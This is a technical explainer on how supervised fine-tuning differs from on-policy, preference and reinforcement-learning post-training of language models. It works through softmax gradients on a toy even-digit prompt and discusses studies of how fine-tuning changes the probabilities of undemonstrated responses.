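# Learning signals in supervised fine-tuning compared with sampling-based and contrastive training

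## What supervised fine-tuning, sampling and comparison train on

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one small piece at a time. In pretraining, developers train it on a very large body of general text. The resulting model can continue almost any passage, but it does not reliably answer questions or carry out instructions. So developers train it further, in a phase called post-training, on data they have chosen for the behaviour they want.

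Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the most basic kind of post-training. Developers collect prompts, each with a written response, and train the model to make those responses more probable. The written responses are the demonstrations. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe the method under its other common name, instruction tuning. (They keep the word "demonstration" for a worked example inside a prompt, which leaves the model's parameters alone. In fine-tuning, a demonstration is something the parameters change to fit.)

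Other methods sample responses from the model and then filter, compare or score them. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of detecting training data in post-trained models, describes the usual modern recipe as SFT combined with direct preference optimization (DPO) and reinforcement learning. DPO trains on pairs of a better and a worse response, while reinforcement learning trains on the model's own scored outputs.

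*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) describes SFT as teaching a model "what to do", while many methods that train on preferences also teach "what not to do". For example, a collection of good answers contains no fabricated citations marked as wrong, so SFT on them never specifically lowers the probability of fabricated citations.

### From tokens to whole responses

A token is the unit of text a language model predicts, usually a word or part of a word. The prefix is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. Given a prefix, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. To generate text, a program draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the prefix and runs the model again. A response generated this way is a sampled output.

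Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the loop with the prefix "So long and thanks for". The model in their figure gives "all" a probability of 0.44. Once "all" has joined the prefix, the model gives "the" a probability of 0.77. The chance of drawing "all the" is the product of the two, about 0.34. The same rule holds at any length. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ of $T$ tokens,

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

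where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Small differences compound under this rule: a hundred tokens at 0.99 each give a response with a probability of only 0.37.

The letter $\pi$ stands for policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. In *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat the prefix as the state, the next token as the action, and the whole response as the trajectory. The language model is therefore the policy, and calling it one draws attention to the fact that each token becomes part of the next prefix, so a small change in one probability can alter which prefixes the model reaches.

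The network does not output probabilities directly. It computes a raw score for each token, the logit $z_i$, and the softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results sum to 1. All tokens share the same denominator, so raising one logit lowers the probability of every other token even if the other logits don't change.

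### A prompt with three right answers

A small example makes it possible to compare training signals on the same numbers. The prompt is "Give one even digit", and the response is a single token. The base model, meaning the model as it stands before fine-tuning, gives these probabilities:

| Token | 2 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Correct? | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

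These five tokens are the whole vocabulary (0 and 6 are left out to keep the arithmetic short). The base model answers correctly with probability 0.80. The demonstration is 8, a correct answer that the model produces with probability 0.10.

The numbers are illustrative, but the design has a precedent in *RL's Razor*. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small network on images of handwritten digits and counted any even digit as a correct label for an image of an even digit, so many different distributions over labels could score 100%. Most requests to a language model also have many acceptable answers, and a demonstration shows one of them.

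The toy example leaves out shared parameters and multi-token responses. Its five logits can change independently, so training can raise the score of 8 without changing the score of 2. A real network computes its logits for all prompts from shared parameters, so an update on one response also shifts the scores of others. The toy example's responses are also only one token long, so it cannot show errors that arise partway through an answer.

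### What supervised fine-tuning minimises

SFT minimises the cross-entropy between a target distribution and the model's probabilities. The target is usually one-hot: it has probability 1 on the demonstrated token and 0 on every other token. Against such a target, cross-entropy reduces to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the demonstrated token. For a whole response the loss is the sum over positions,

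$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(x, y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

In the toy, the loss on the demonstration is $-\ln 0.10 \approx 2.30$. It would fall to 0.69 if the model gave 8 a probability of 0.5, and to 0 if the model always answered 8. The value depends on nothing except the probability of 8. It would still be 2.30 if the remaining 0.90 sat entirely on 3 and 7, although that model would be wrong nine times out of ten. (The gradient of the loss does reach the other tokens, through the softmax.)

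The prefix $y_{<t}$ in the formula comes from the demonstration, an arrangement called teacher forcing. Suppose the demonstrated response is "The digit is 8", but the model, left to itself, would begin with "Sure". During training the model still predicts the last token after "The digit is", and no prefix beginning with "Sure" occurs. Teacher forcing takes little compute because the full response is known in advance. A mask hides the later tokens from each prediction, so the network can compute the predictions for all positions in one pass. But, as Ren notes, training then differs from use, where the prefix consists of the model's own tokens, including any mistakes it has already made.

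### Measuring distance, spread and success

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

The KL divergence is an average over outputs drawn from $p$, the distribution written first, so swapping the two distributions changes its value. Suppose training leaves the toy model with probability 0.96 on 8 and 0.01 on each of the other tokens. With the base model first, the divergence is 2.76, and most of it comes from 2 and 4, which the base model often produced and the new model almost never does. With the new model first, the divergence is 2.06, and the answer 8 has almost all the weight in the average. Researchers call the divergence forward KL when the model being trained comes second and reverse KL when it comes first.

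Training uses both orders of the KL divergence. Minimising cross-entropy against a fixed target is the same as minimising the forward KL from that target to the model, so SFT is a forward-KL method. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh et al., 2024) gives the usual goal of preference training as expected reward minus a penalty, which is the reverse KL from the model to a fixed reference model.

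Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible outputs:

$$H(p) = -\sum_y p(y) \log p(y).$$

The base model in the toy example has an entropy of 1.39, against a maximum of 1.61 for five equally likely tokens. A model that always answers 8 has an entropy of 0.

A training method also needs a way to tell good outputs from bad. A verifier is a procedure or model that judges whether an output is correct or good. In the toy example, it tests whether the output is even. A verifier can check only part of an output. In the mathematics experiments of Shenfeld and colleagues, it compared the final answer with the known one and ignored the reasoning. Where no such check exists, developers often train a reward model, a separate network that learns from human comparisons to score each response. Tajwar and colleagues point out that when a model trains on its own newly sampled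 outputs using a reward model, the scores still come from the reward model, not from people.

Given a verifier, pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled outputs is correct. If each independent sample is correct with probability $s$,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - s)^k.$$

For the base model, pass@1 is 0.80 and pass@2 is 0.96. If 8 were the only correct answer, pass@1 would be 0.10 and pass@10 would be 0.65. A method that draws many samples can therefore produce outputs that rarely appear in a single sample.

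The advantage of an output is its reward relative to a baseline, often the average reward for the same prompt:

$$A(x, y) = r(x, y) - b(x).$$

If an even digit earns a reward of 1 and an odd digit earns 0, the base model's average reward is 0.80. Subtracting this average as a baseline gives each even digit an advantage of +0.20 and each odd digit an advantage of −0.80. A sampled odd digit therefore gives the model a signal to lower that digit's probability, even though its reward is zero and not negative.

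### Who wrote the output, and does training push any output down?

The losses of SFT and of a basic form of reinforcement learning look much alike once they stand next to each other, as Shenfeld and colleagues set them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{demonstrations}}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[A(x, y)\,\log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

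Both change the log-probability of some output $y$. They differ in where $y$ comes from and in the factor $A$, which can be negative.

Training is on-policy when the model learns from its own current outputs, and off-policy when the outputs come from another source. Zhao and colleagues count the outputs of a stronger model, or of an earlier version of the same model, as off-policy. The distinction determines which prefixes the model trains on. Off-policy text can contain behaviour that the model would rarely or never produce. On-policy text covers the situations that the model gets into, but it is limited to what sampling turns up. *Finetuning with Sampling* (Karan, Chen and Du, 2026) describes the extreme case, in which no sample for a prompt is correct, so all the rewards are equal and reinforcement learning has nothing to learn from. In the toy example, ten samples from the base model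 fail to include 8 about 35% of the time, whereas the demonstration supplies it directly.

A negative signal is an update that lowers the probability of a particular output because a person or a verifier judged it bad. SFT can lower an output's probability without such a judgement. When it raises the probability of 8, the softmax lowers the probabilities of 2 and 4 as well as those of 3 and 7, though none of them has been judged.

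Crossing the two distinctions gives four kinds of training:

| | No output pushed down | Some output pushed down |
|---|---|---|
| **Outputs from another source** | SFT on demonstrations. *Toy: raise 8.* | Preference pairs from a fixed dataset. *Toy: raise 8 relative to 3.* |
| **Outputs sampled from the model in training** | Training on the model's own correct outputs. *Toy: draw 2, 4, 3, 2; discard 3; raise 2 and 4.* | Reinforcement learning on sampled outputs. *Toy: draw 2, 4, 3, 2; raise 2 and 4; lower 3.* |

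Training a model on its own correct outputs is still SFT, but the responses come from the model itself. *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a common version, rejection sampling fine-tuning, in which the model generates the training responses and is then trained on them with ordinary SFT. Standard DPO is a preference method. The usual example of reinforcement learning for language models is now Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to each prompt and computes each response's advantage relative to the group.

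Some methods do not fit neatly into one cell of the table. The pairs in a preference dataset were often sampled from the model that training starts from, so they are close to on-policy at the first step and become less so as the model changes. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) classes DPO as off-policy because it draws no new responses during training, which is a workable criterion. The same paper also classes DPO as reinforcement learning, so the label "RL" alone does not determine which cell a method belongs in. Rejection sampling is also hard to place, because a developer can sample once and keep training on those responses as they become outdated, or sample again after every update. Tajwar and colleagues track this separately as sample reuse. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, makes one update per sampled response,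 while its successor PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) can make several.

Even with blurred borders, the grid helps avoid a common mistake in reading experiments. SFT and GRPO sit in opposite corners. If GRPO does better, the reason may be that the model wrote the outputs, that training pushed the bad ones down, or both. Comparing only these two methods cannot separate the explanations. That requires the other two cells, which is why Shenfeld and colleagues tested methods from all four when they asked why reinforcement learning forgets less.

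## Working out what one demonstration does to every other token

SFT lowers the score of every token the demonstrator did not write, even though nobody has judged those tokens bad. Differentiating the loss through the softmax gives the size of each change.

### The gradient of cross-entropy

Consider one position in a response, and let $y$ be the demonstrated token there. With the softmax written out, the loss at that position is

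$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

The gradient is the list of this loss's derivatives, one for each logit. The term $-z_y$ contributes −1 to the derivative for the demonstrated token and nothing to the others. The logarithm of the sum contributes $e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$ to the derivative for token $k$, and that fraction is simply $p_k$. So

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \mathbb{1}[k = y],$$

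where the last symbol is 1 for the demonstrated token and 0 for all others. The gradient is the predicted probability minus the one-hot target. Gradient descent moves each logit in the opposite direction: with step size $\eta$, the demonstrated token's logit rises by $\eta(1 - p_y)$ and every other token's logit falls by $\eta\, p_k$.

The formula is much older than large language models. *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch* (2011) gives the same expression for a network that tags words. *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (2026) also shows that the derivatives sum to zero, so the upward push on the demonstrated token equals the combined downward push on all the other tokens.

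*Weak-Driven Learning* (2026) points out that SFT pushes down each undemonstrated token by an amount equal to the probability the model gives it. SFT therefore pushes down hardest on the most probable alternative, which is often right when the model is already fairly good at the task.

In the toy example, the new probabilities can be calculated exactly from the pushes. In a real network, positions share parameters, so the formula gives only the direction in which one position pushes, and other positions in the training data may reinforce or cancel that push.

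### One step on the even-digit prompt

This example takes one step of size 1 from the base model, with 8 as the demonstration. Each token's new probability is its old probability times $e$ raised to the change in its logit, divided by the sum of these products over all tokens, which is 0.913.

| Token | 2 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct? | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Probability before | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.150 | 0.050 |
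| Change in logit | −0.40 | −0.30 | +0.90 | −0.15 | −0.05 |
| Probability after | 0.294 | 0.243 | 0.269 | 0.141 | 0.052 |

The token 2 loses the most probability, even though it is also a right answer. Of the 0.90 of downward push, 0.70 falls on 2 and 4, which together lose 0.163 of probability. That is almost as much as the 0.169 that 8 gains, so the chance of a correct answer (any even digit) rises only from 0.800 to about 0.806.

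The wrong answer 7 has gone up slightly, even though the update lowered its logit. *SRFT* (2025) describes the SFT gradient as decreasing the probabilities of all other tokens, each in proportion to its current probability. That is right for the logits but not always for the probabilities. What matters for a probability is how its logit moves relative to the rest. The softmax derivatives in *A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples* (2024) make this precise. For small changes $\Delta z$,

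$$\Delta p_k \approx p_k \Big( \Delta z_k - \sum_j p_j\, \Delta z_j \Big),$$

so a token gains if its logit falls by less than the probability-weighted average. In the toy example that average is −0.185, and the logit of 7 falls by only 0.05. If the update had raised the logit of 8 by 0.90 and left the others alone, 7 would have dropped to 0.044 and the even digits would have reached 0.825. The downward pushes cost accuracy here because most of their weight falls on right answers.

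With a smaller step size of 0.1, the probability of the wrong answer 3 also rises, from 0.1500 to 0.1504, and the total probability of the even digits falls from 0.800 to 0.799, so a correct demonstration makes the model very slightly less accurate. The drop is temporary, because repeated steps move all the probability towards 8, which is correct. It also depends on the particular numbers, since a base model that put more weight on 3 and less on 2 would improve from the start. Still, the example shows that raising the probability of one right answer can lower the total probability of right answers.

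A second step of size 1 raises the probability of 8 to 0.490 and the combined probability of the even digits to 0.849, while 7 falls to 0.043, below where it began. Since 8 is now the most likely token, a program that always picks the most likely token would output it every time. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (2026) contrasts cross-entropy with a margin loss, which stops pushing once the leading token is far enough ahead. Cross-entropy keeps driving the likelihoods apart because its gradient vanishes only when the demonstrated token has probability 1, which no finite set of logits can reach. With enough steps, the toy run gets arbitrarily close to 100% accuracy, and the probabilities of 2 and 4 fall almost to zero along with those of 3 and 7.

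Neither the loss nor its gradient contains information about which digits are even. Suppose the prompt had been "Give one digit above 6", with the same base probabilities and the same demonstration. Then 7 and 8 would be right, and 2, 3 and 4 would be wrong. Every logit would move by the same amount as before, but accuracy would rise from 0.15 to 0.32. Whether the downward pushes help depends on the base model's probabilities, which the demonstration does not determine.

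The push on the demonstrated token, $1 - p_y$, has a similar weakness, because it is largest when the model gives that token the lowest probability. A demonstration of 2 would get an upward push of 0.60, against 0.90 for 8. If the demonstrator had mistyped and written 7, the push would be 0.95, the largest of all. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a source of both the strength and the fragility of SFT. An unlikely token may teach the model something new, or it may be an error or just an unusual choice of words, and SFT pushes it up equally hard in each case.

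### Does cross-entropy penalise the tokens it leaves out?

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, where they propose adding a penalty on rejected responses to the SFT loss, argue that cross-entropy gives "no direct penalty or compensation for the logits of non-answer tokens". They write the loss at each position as a sum over the whole vocabulary,

$$-\sum_{i} y_i \log p_i,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for the demonstrated token and 0 for every other. In the toy example the terms for 2, 4, 3 and 7 all have a coefficient of zero.

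The sentence in the ORPO paper correctly describes the written loss, but it is wrong as a claim about logits, which is how the paper states it. If the probabilities could vary independently, the derivative of the loss with respect to the probability of 2 would be zero. But the softmax ties the probabilities together, and the derivative with respect to the *logit* of 2 is 0.40.

*Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a more careful version of the same idea. It rewrites the cross-entropy gradient as a reinforcement learning update in which a single token is the whole episode. The model samples a token from its own probabilities and receives a reward, and the update is the average of the reward times the gradient of the token's log-probability. For this to match SFT, the reward must be $1/p_y$ for the demonstrated token and exactly 0 for all others. In the toy example,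 the model samples 8 a tenth of the time and receives a reward of 10 when it does. On this account the undemonstrated tokens receive no penalty, and their probabilities fall only because the softmax must sum to 1 as the probability of 8 rises.

However, the other tokens' reward of zero depends on the choice of baseline. The average reward in this scheme is 0.10 × 10 = 1. Reinforcement learning usually subtracts this average as a baseline, which gives 8 an advantage of +9 and each other token an advantage of −1. The average update is still +0.90 on the logit of 8 and −0.40 on the logit of 2, so "no reward" and "a penalty of one" describe the same update.

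What both descriptions have in common matters more: 2 and 3 get the same number. An evenness checker would have scored them differently. Cross-entropy behaves like reinforcement learning with a verifier that accepts 8 and rejects everything else, including the other right answers. So the thing missing from SFT is any *distinction among* the tokens left out. (Recasting SFT this way doesn't make it on-policy either. As Li and colleagues note, the sampled tokens in the rewritten formula are the model's own, but the prefixes still come from the demonstrations.)

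Hong and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small language model, on the preferred responses from HH-RLHF, a dataset that pairs a preferred and a rejected response to each prompt. The log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses rose together, even though the model had trained only on the preferred ones. The researchers attribute the rise for rejected responses to the missing penalty.

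The logit gradient suggests a different account. A rejected response diverges from the preferred one at some token, and after that its prefixes no longer match the training text. The downward pushes at the demonstrated positions affect those later tokens only indirectly, through shared parameters. If training makes dialogue in general more likely, a rejected piece of dialogue can become more likely too. The observation therefore supports adding a negative signal for whole responses, but it isn't evidence against a substantial downward push at every trained position.

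### Rejecting the model's own samples

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduces self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which needs no new human data to create the explicit rejections that SFT lacks. The model generates a response to each prompt in the SFT dataset, and training then teaches it to prefer the demonstration to its own response. The model's response counts as the worse of the two because the model wrote it, and nobody checks whether it is bad.

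Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that one version of this method has the same expected gradient as plain SFT. Their version uses a linear loss and draws the rejected response $y'$ from the model as it currently stands:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{linear}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)}\right].$$

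Here $y$ is the demonstration and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model. Because the reference model does not change during training, it drops out of the gradient. The part that concerns $y$ is then the SFT gradient, and the theorem comes down to showing that the part that concerns $y'$ averages to zero. For a given prompt, with the responses treated as drawn samples that the update then pushes down,

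$$\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y' \mid x)\big] = \sum_{y'} \pi(y' \mid x)\, \frac{\nabla \pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi(y' \mid x)} = \nabla \sum_{y'} \pi(y' \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

The probabilities of all responses sum to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the gradient of the sum is zero. This holds for responses of any length and for any network. Swamy and colleagues compare it to running REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for every output, where the average update is zero. The zero gradient is also why subtracting a baseline left the average update unchanged in the previous example.

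The digit 2 illustrates the cancellation. The model samples 2 with probability 0.40, and rejecting it lowers the logit of 2 by 0.60. The model samples some other token with probability 0.60, and rejecting that token raises the logit of 2 by 0.40. Weighted by their probabilities, the two changes are −0.24 and +0.24, which sum to zero.

Considering the preferred and rejected tokens together also shows that the average update equals the SFT update. In the toy example, $\log \pi(8) - \log \pi(y')$ equals $z_8 - z_{y'}$ because the softmax denominator cancels. One step therefore raises the logit of 8 by 1 and lowers the logit of the sampled token by 1. The model samples 2 in 40% of cases, so the logit of 2 falls by 0.40 on average. It samples 8 in 10% of cases, and the two changes then cancel, so the logit of 8 rises by 0.90 on average.

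So ordinary SFT already pushes down the model's own tokens on average, and the softmax computes that average exactly. *Notes on Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling* (2014) describes older language models for which summing over a large vocabulary took too much computation, so researchers used samples to estimate the log-likelihood gradient's average under the model's own distribution. Linear SPIN also uses samples, although it doesn't need to. It has to generate responses and gets a noisier version of the SFT update.

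If training uses the verifier to reject only odd samples, the own-sample part of the update no longer averages to zero. On average, it lowers the logits of 3 and 7 by 0.12 and 0.04, and raises those of 2, 4 and 8 by 0.08, 0.06 and 0.02. Every right answer, including those nobody demonstrated, gains relative to every wrong one. In the linear setting, contrast with the model's own samples adds nothing to SFT on average unless something distinguishes between those samples.

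The theorem does not cover SPIN as Chen and colleagues run it. They rejected the linear loss because its value has no lower bound and training could drive the log-probability of the model's own responses towards minus infinity. The linear loss has the same gradient as SFT, which is quite stable, but only when the current model produces the samples. In their algorithm, the rejected responses come from a frozen copy of the model from the previous round. If the base model is frozen and used this way in the toy example, every linear step lowers the logit of 2 by another 0.40, however rare 2 has become. Under SFT, or linear SPIN with fresh samples, the push shrinks as the probability of 2 falls.

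Chen and colleagues instead use a logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-t})$, where $t$ measures how far the new model has moved towards the demonstration and away from the sample, relative to the frozen copy. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives this as the common choice in practice. At the start of a round the two models are identical, so every pair has the same weight and the expected update still points in the SFT direction. After that, the weights differ. For example, if the toy model has taken the single step in the table and the loss's scaling constant is 1, a pair whose rejected sample is 2 has a weight of 0.21, and a pair whose rejected sample is 7 has a weight of 0.28. The proof no longer applies because the samples are weighted unequally, but the weights still don't depend on which digits are even.

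In practice, SPIN improved a model that had already been through SFT. Starting from a 7-billion-parameter model, Chen and colleagues raised the average score on six benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16 over several rounds, while further epochs of SFT on the same dataset added no more than 1%. This gain does not contradict the theorem, because SPIN's loss and the source of its samples both differ from the linear case. The comparison changes both at once, so it doesn't show which one produced the gain. Chen and colleagues also prove that, under ideal conditions, SPIN stops improving exactly when the model matches the distribution of the demonstrations, which SFT also moves toward.

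### One demonstration per prefix, or many

Everything so far assumes one demonstration per prompt. The same loss behaves much better with many. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) gives the gradient for any target distribution $Q$ as $p_k - Q_k$. Averaging the SFT gradient over several demonstrations of one prefix has the same effect as using the observed frequencies of their next tokens as $Q$.

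Suppose a hundred people answer the even-digit prompt, and 50 write 2, 30 write 4 and 20 write 8. One step of size 1 from the base model now raises the logits of 2 and 8 by 0.10 each, leaves the logit of 4 unchanged, and lowers the logits of 3 by 0.15 and 7 by 0.05. Only the wrong answers go down, without any verifier, because the people avoided odd digits and between them covered the even ones. Training converges when the model gives 2, 4 and 8 probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20.

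*Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models* (2024) sets up next-token training in general along these lines. It groups the training data by distinct context and assigns each context the frequencies of the tokens that followed it. The loss then has a floor, which *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) identifies as the entropy of those frequencies. For the hundred answers the floor is 1.03, since no model can predict which even digit the next person will write. As the number of demonstrations grows, the observed frequencies approach the true ones, and cross-entropy recovers them. (At a hundred, a token with a true share of 0.50 will typically be off by about 0.05.)

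With one demonstration, the token 8 has an observed frequency of 1 and every other token has a frequency of 0. The entropy floor drops to zero, and the model that minimizes the loss always answers 8. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) observes that a token can have zero frequency either because it is not a valid continuation or because it is valid but happened not to be sampled. A human reader can tell that 3 is invalid and 2 is valid but unsampled, but both have a frequency of 0 in the data.

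If the demonstrator is picked at random from the group of a hundred, the SFT gradient averaged over the possible demonstrators equals the gradient for the full frequencies, so one small step is right on average. But if training continues on that one demonstration until the loss is close to zero, the model fits what was particular to that demonstrator as well as what the group had in common.

Most SFT data is closer to the case where each prefix has a single demonstration. A common opening such as "The answer is" may recur, but two people's solutions to the same problem usually diverge within a sentence, and after that each prefix tends to occur only once. Xie and colleagues describe counting how often a token follows a given prefix as intractable in SFT, and this problem motivates many alternatives to the one-hot target.

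Real networks have an advantage over the toy model because they compute similar internal representations for similar prompts, such as "Give one even digit" and "Name an even number below ten". If the demonstrated answer is 8 for one prompt and 4 for the other, both demonstrations update the shared parameters, and the model may learn to give both answers some probability on each prompt, even though the data contains only one answer per prompt. This can bring SFT closer to the many-demonstration case. The benefit depends on how well the network's representations capture which prompts are alike, and a model with enough capacity can still memorise each answer separately if it is trained for long enough.

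## Checking what happens to whole responses nobody demonstrated

The gradient at a single token shows how SFT pushes the logits at a position it trains on, but a developer usually needs to know whether a response that never appeared in the data, good or bad, has become more likely. This is hard to derive mathematically because the parameters are shared, so an update that fits one response also changes the logits at every other prefix.

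Hong and colleagues made an early observation of this effect in a pilot with OPT-350M. The log-probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses rose, and those of the rejected responses were sometimes higher. But the pilot followed only these two kinds of response, so it can't show whether the rejected ones became more likely because they answered the same prompt, because they were dialogue, or just because they were English.

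*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) tracks fourteen kinds of response during SFT and derives a formula for how one update affects the model's predictions on other examples.

### How an update on one example reaches another

Let $x_u$ be a prompt in the training data, with demonstration $y_u$, and let $x_o$ be a prompt whose predictions someone is observing. For one-token responses and a small step size $\eta$, the log-probabilities at $x_o$ change by approximately

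$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\; A(x_o)\; K(x_o, x_u)\; G(x_u, y_u).$$

The rightmost term in the formula, $G$, is the gap between prediction and target at the trained example. For SFT, it is the familiar gradient, the predicted probabilities minus the one-hot target. $G$ sets the direction and strength of the update, and it shrinks as the model fits the demonstration.

$K$, the empirical neural tangent kernel, measures the similarity between the trained and the observed example. It multiplies the gradients of the logits at the two examples, so it is large when the same parameter changes would move the logits at both. This similarity depends on the network and need not match a reader's sense of which prompts are alike.

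$A$ depends only on the current prediction at $x_o$. It turns changes in logits into changes in log-probability by subtracting from each one the average logit change, weighted by the current probabilities. Because of this subtraction, the wrong answer 7 could gain probability in the toy example even though its logit fell.

A second toy prompt shows the effect of the similarity term. Suppose the model answers "Give one odd digit" with 3 with probability 0.50, 7 with 0.30, 8 with 0.10, and 2 and 4 with 0.05 each. Suppose also that half of every logit change on the even prompt carries over to the odd one. One training step of size 1 on the even prompt, with 8 as the demonstration, then raises the probability of 8 on the odd prompt from 0.10 to 0.157. The probability of a correct answer to the odd prompt falls from 0.80 to 0.76, although nobody trained on that prompt. If nothing carried over,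 the predictions on the odd prompt would not change.

Ren and Sutherland show the same effect with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Training on an image of a 4 raises the probability of the label 4 on other images of 4s, and also on images of 9s, which look similar. It hardly changes predictions on images that look different.

For longer responses, the text written so far becomes part of the input, and training on each token of a demonstration affects every token of the observed response. A 100-token demonstration therefore contributes 100 terms to the change at each observed token. Calculating $K$ for all those pairs in a language model would take a huge amount of compute, so Ren and Sutherland estimated a lower bound on its size from the changes they saw. Their analysis assumes that each example's relative influence on the others stays roughly constant during training,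 and their estimates were fairly stable. Still, the formula is more useful for deciding what to measure than for predicting how a particular response's probability will change.

### Following fourteen kinds of response

Ren and Sutherland drew 5,000 training examples from each of two preference datasets, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback. They trained Pythia models (410 million to 2.8 billion parameters) and Qwen1.5 models (0.5 and 1.8 billion) on only the preferred responses. From each training set, they picked 500 prompts as probes and prepared fourteen kinds of response to each. Every 25 updates (100 examples), they recorded the log-probability of each response and averaged the results for each kind over the 500 prompts.

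| Response to a training prompt | Log-probability during SFT |
|---|---|
| The demonstration | Rises throughout |
| ChatGPT's rephrasings of the demonstration | Rise slightly, then fall |
| The dispreferred response from the dataset | Rises slightly, then falls |
| A good answer to a question outside the training set | Rises slightly, then falls |
| An unrelated English sentence | Rises slightly, then falls, usually turning earlier |
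| The demonstration's words in random order | Falls throughout |
| The demonstration for a different training question | Rises throughout, more slowly than the right one |

The remaining kinds of response include the model's own answer from before training, the model's own rephrasing of the demonstration, and rephrasings of the dispreferred response. The SFT curves for five models, from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, follow similar trends on both datasets and differ slightly between the Pythia and Qwen families.

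These curves partly explain the pilot by Hong and colleagues. Dispreferred responses became more likely at first, but so did unrelated English sentences, so much of the early gain had nothing to do with answering the prompt. In Ren and Sutherland's runs, the gain later reversed over several passes through the same 5,000 examples, whereas the pilot shows only a rise. A difference in training length is a plausible explanation, but it is untested, and the two experiments also used different models and training runs.

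Ren and Sutherland explain the rise and fall by two opposing effects. Training on a demonstration pulls up the probability of similar responses, but because probabilities must sum to 1, it also pushes down every response except the demonstration. As the model fits the demonstration, the gap $G$ shrinks and the upward pull weakens until the downward push is stronger. On this account, scrambled text falls from the start because it is too unlike the demonstration to benefit from the pull.

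The evidence for the pull is good. Rephrasings of the preferred response fell more slowly than the model's own original answer, while rephrasings of the dispreferred response fell about as fast as that answer. When Ren and Sutherland trained a model on the dispreferred responses instead, the pattern reversed. They changed the training text but kept the same probes, so a peculiarity of the rephrasings can't easily explain the difference.

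The account of the downward push is less convincing. A demonstration whose log-probability rises from −130 to −90, as the average did in one of Ren and Sutherland's runs, still has a probability of only about $10^{-39}$, so its gain removes almost no probability from other complete responses. The sum-to-one rule matters at individual tokens, and once a rephrasing has departed from the demonstration's wording, training on the demonstration can affect the rephrasing's later words only through $K$. Consistent with this, Ren and Sutherland estimate a large downward influence on scrambled text late in training, although under their explanation its similarity to the demonstration should be very small.

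A shrinking gap also doesn't explain why the downward push wins, because the upward and downward pushes on the logits at each trained token are equal in total and weaken together. Another possibility is that the first few hundred examples teach the model what the demonstrations have in common, such as the dialogue format, and repeated passes teach it the exact wording of each one. That would also produce a rise followed by a fall. The toy example produces this shape without any similarity between prompts, as the wrong answer 7 goes from 0.050 to 0.052 and then to 0.043 over two steps. The shape of a curve is therefore weak evidence for any one mechanism, and controls like the swap of training text provide stronger evidence.

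The experimental validation in Ren's thesis covers models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters and medium-sized datasets. *SRFT* partly supports the findings with a larger model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math. Starting from that model, SFT moved the output probabilities further from the base model's than reinforcement learning did. This measures total movement, so it doesn't show whether rephrasings, errors or scrambled strings became more or less likely.

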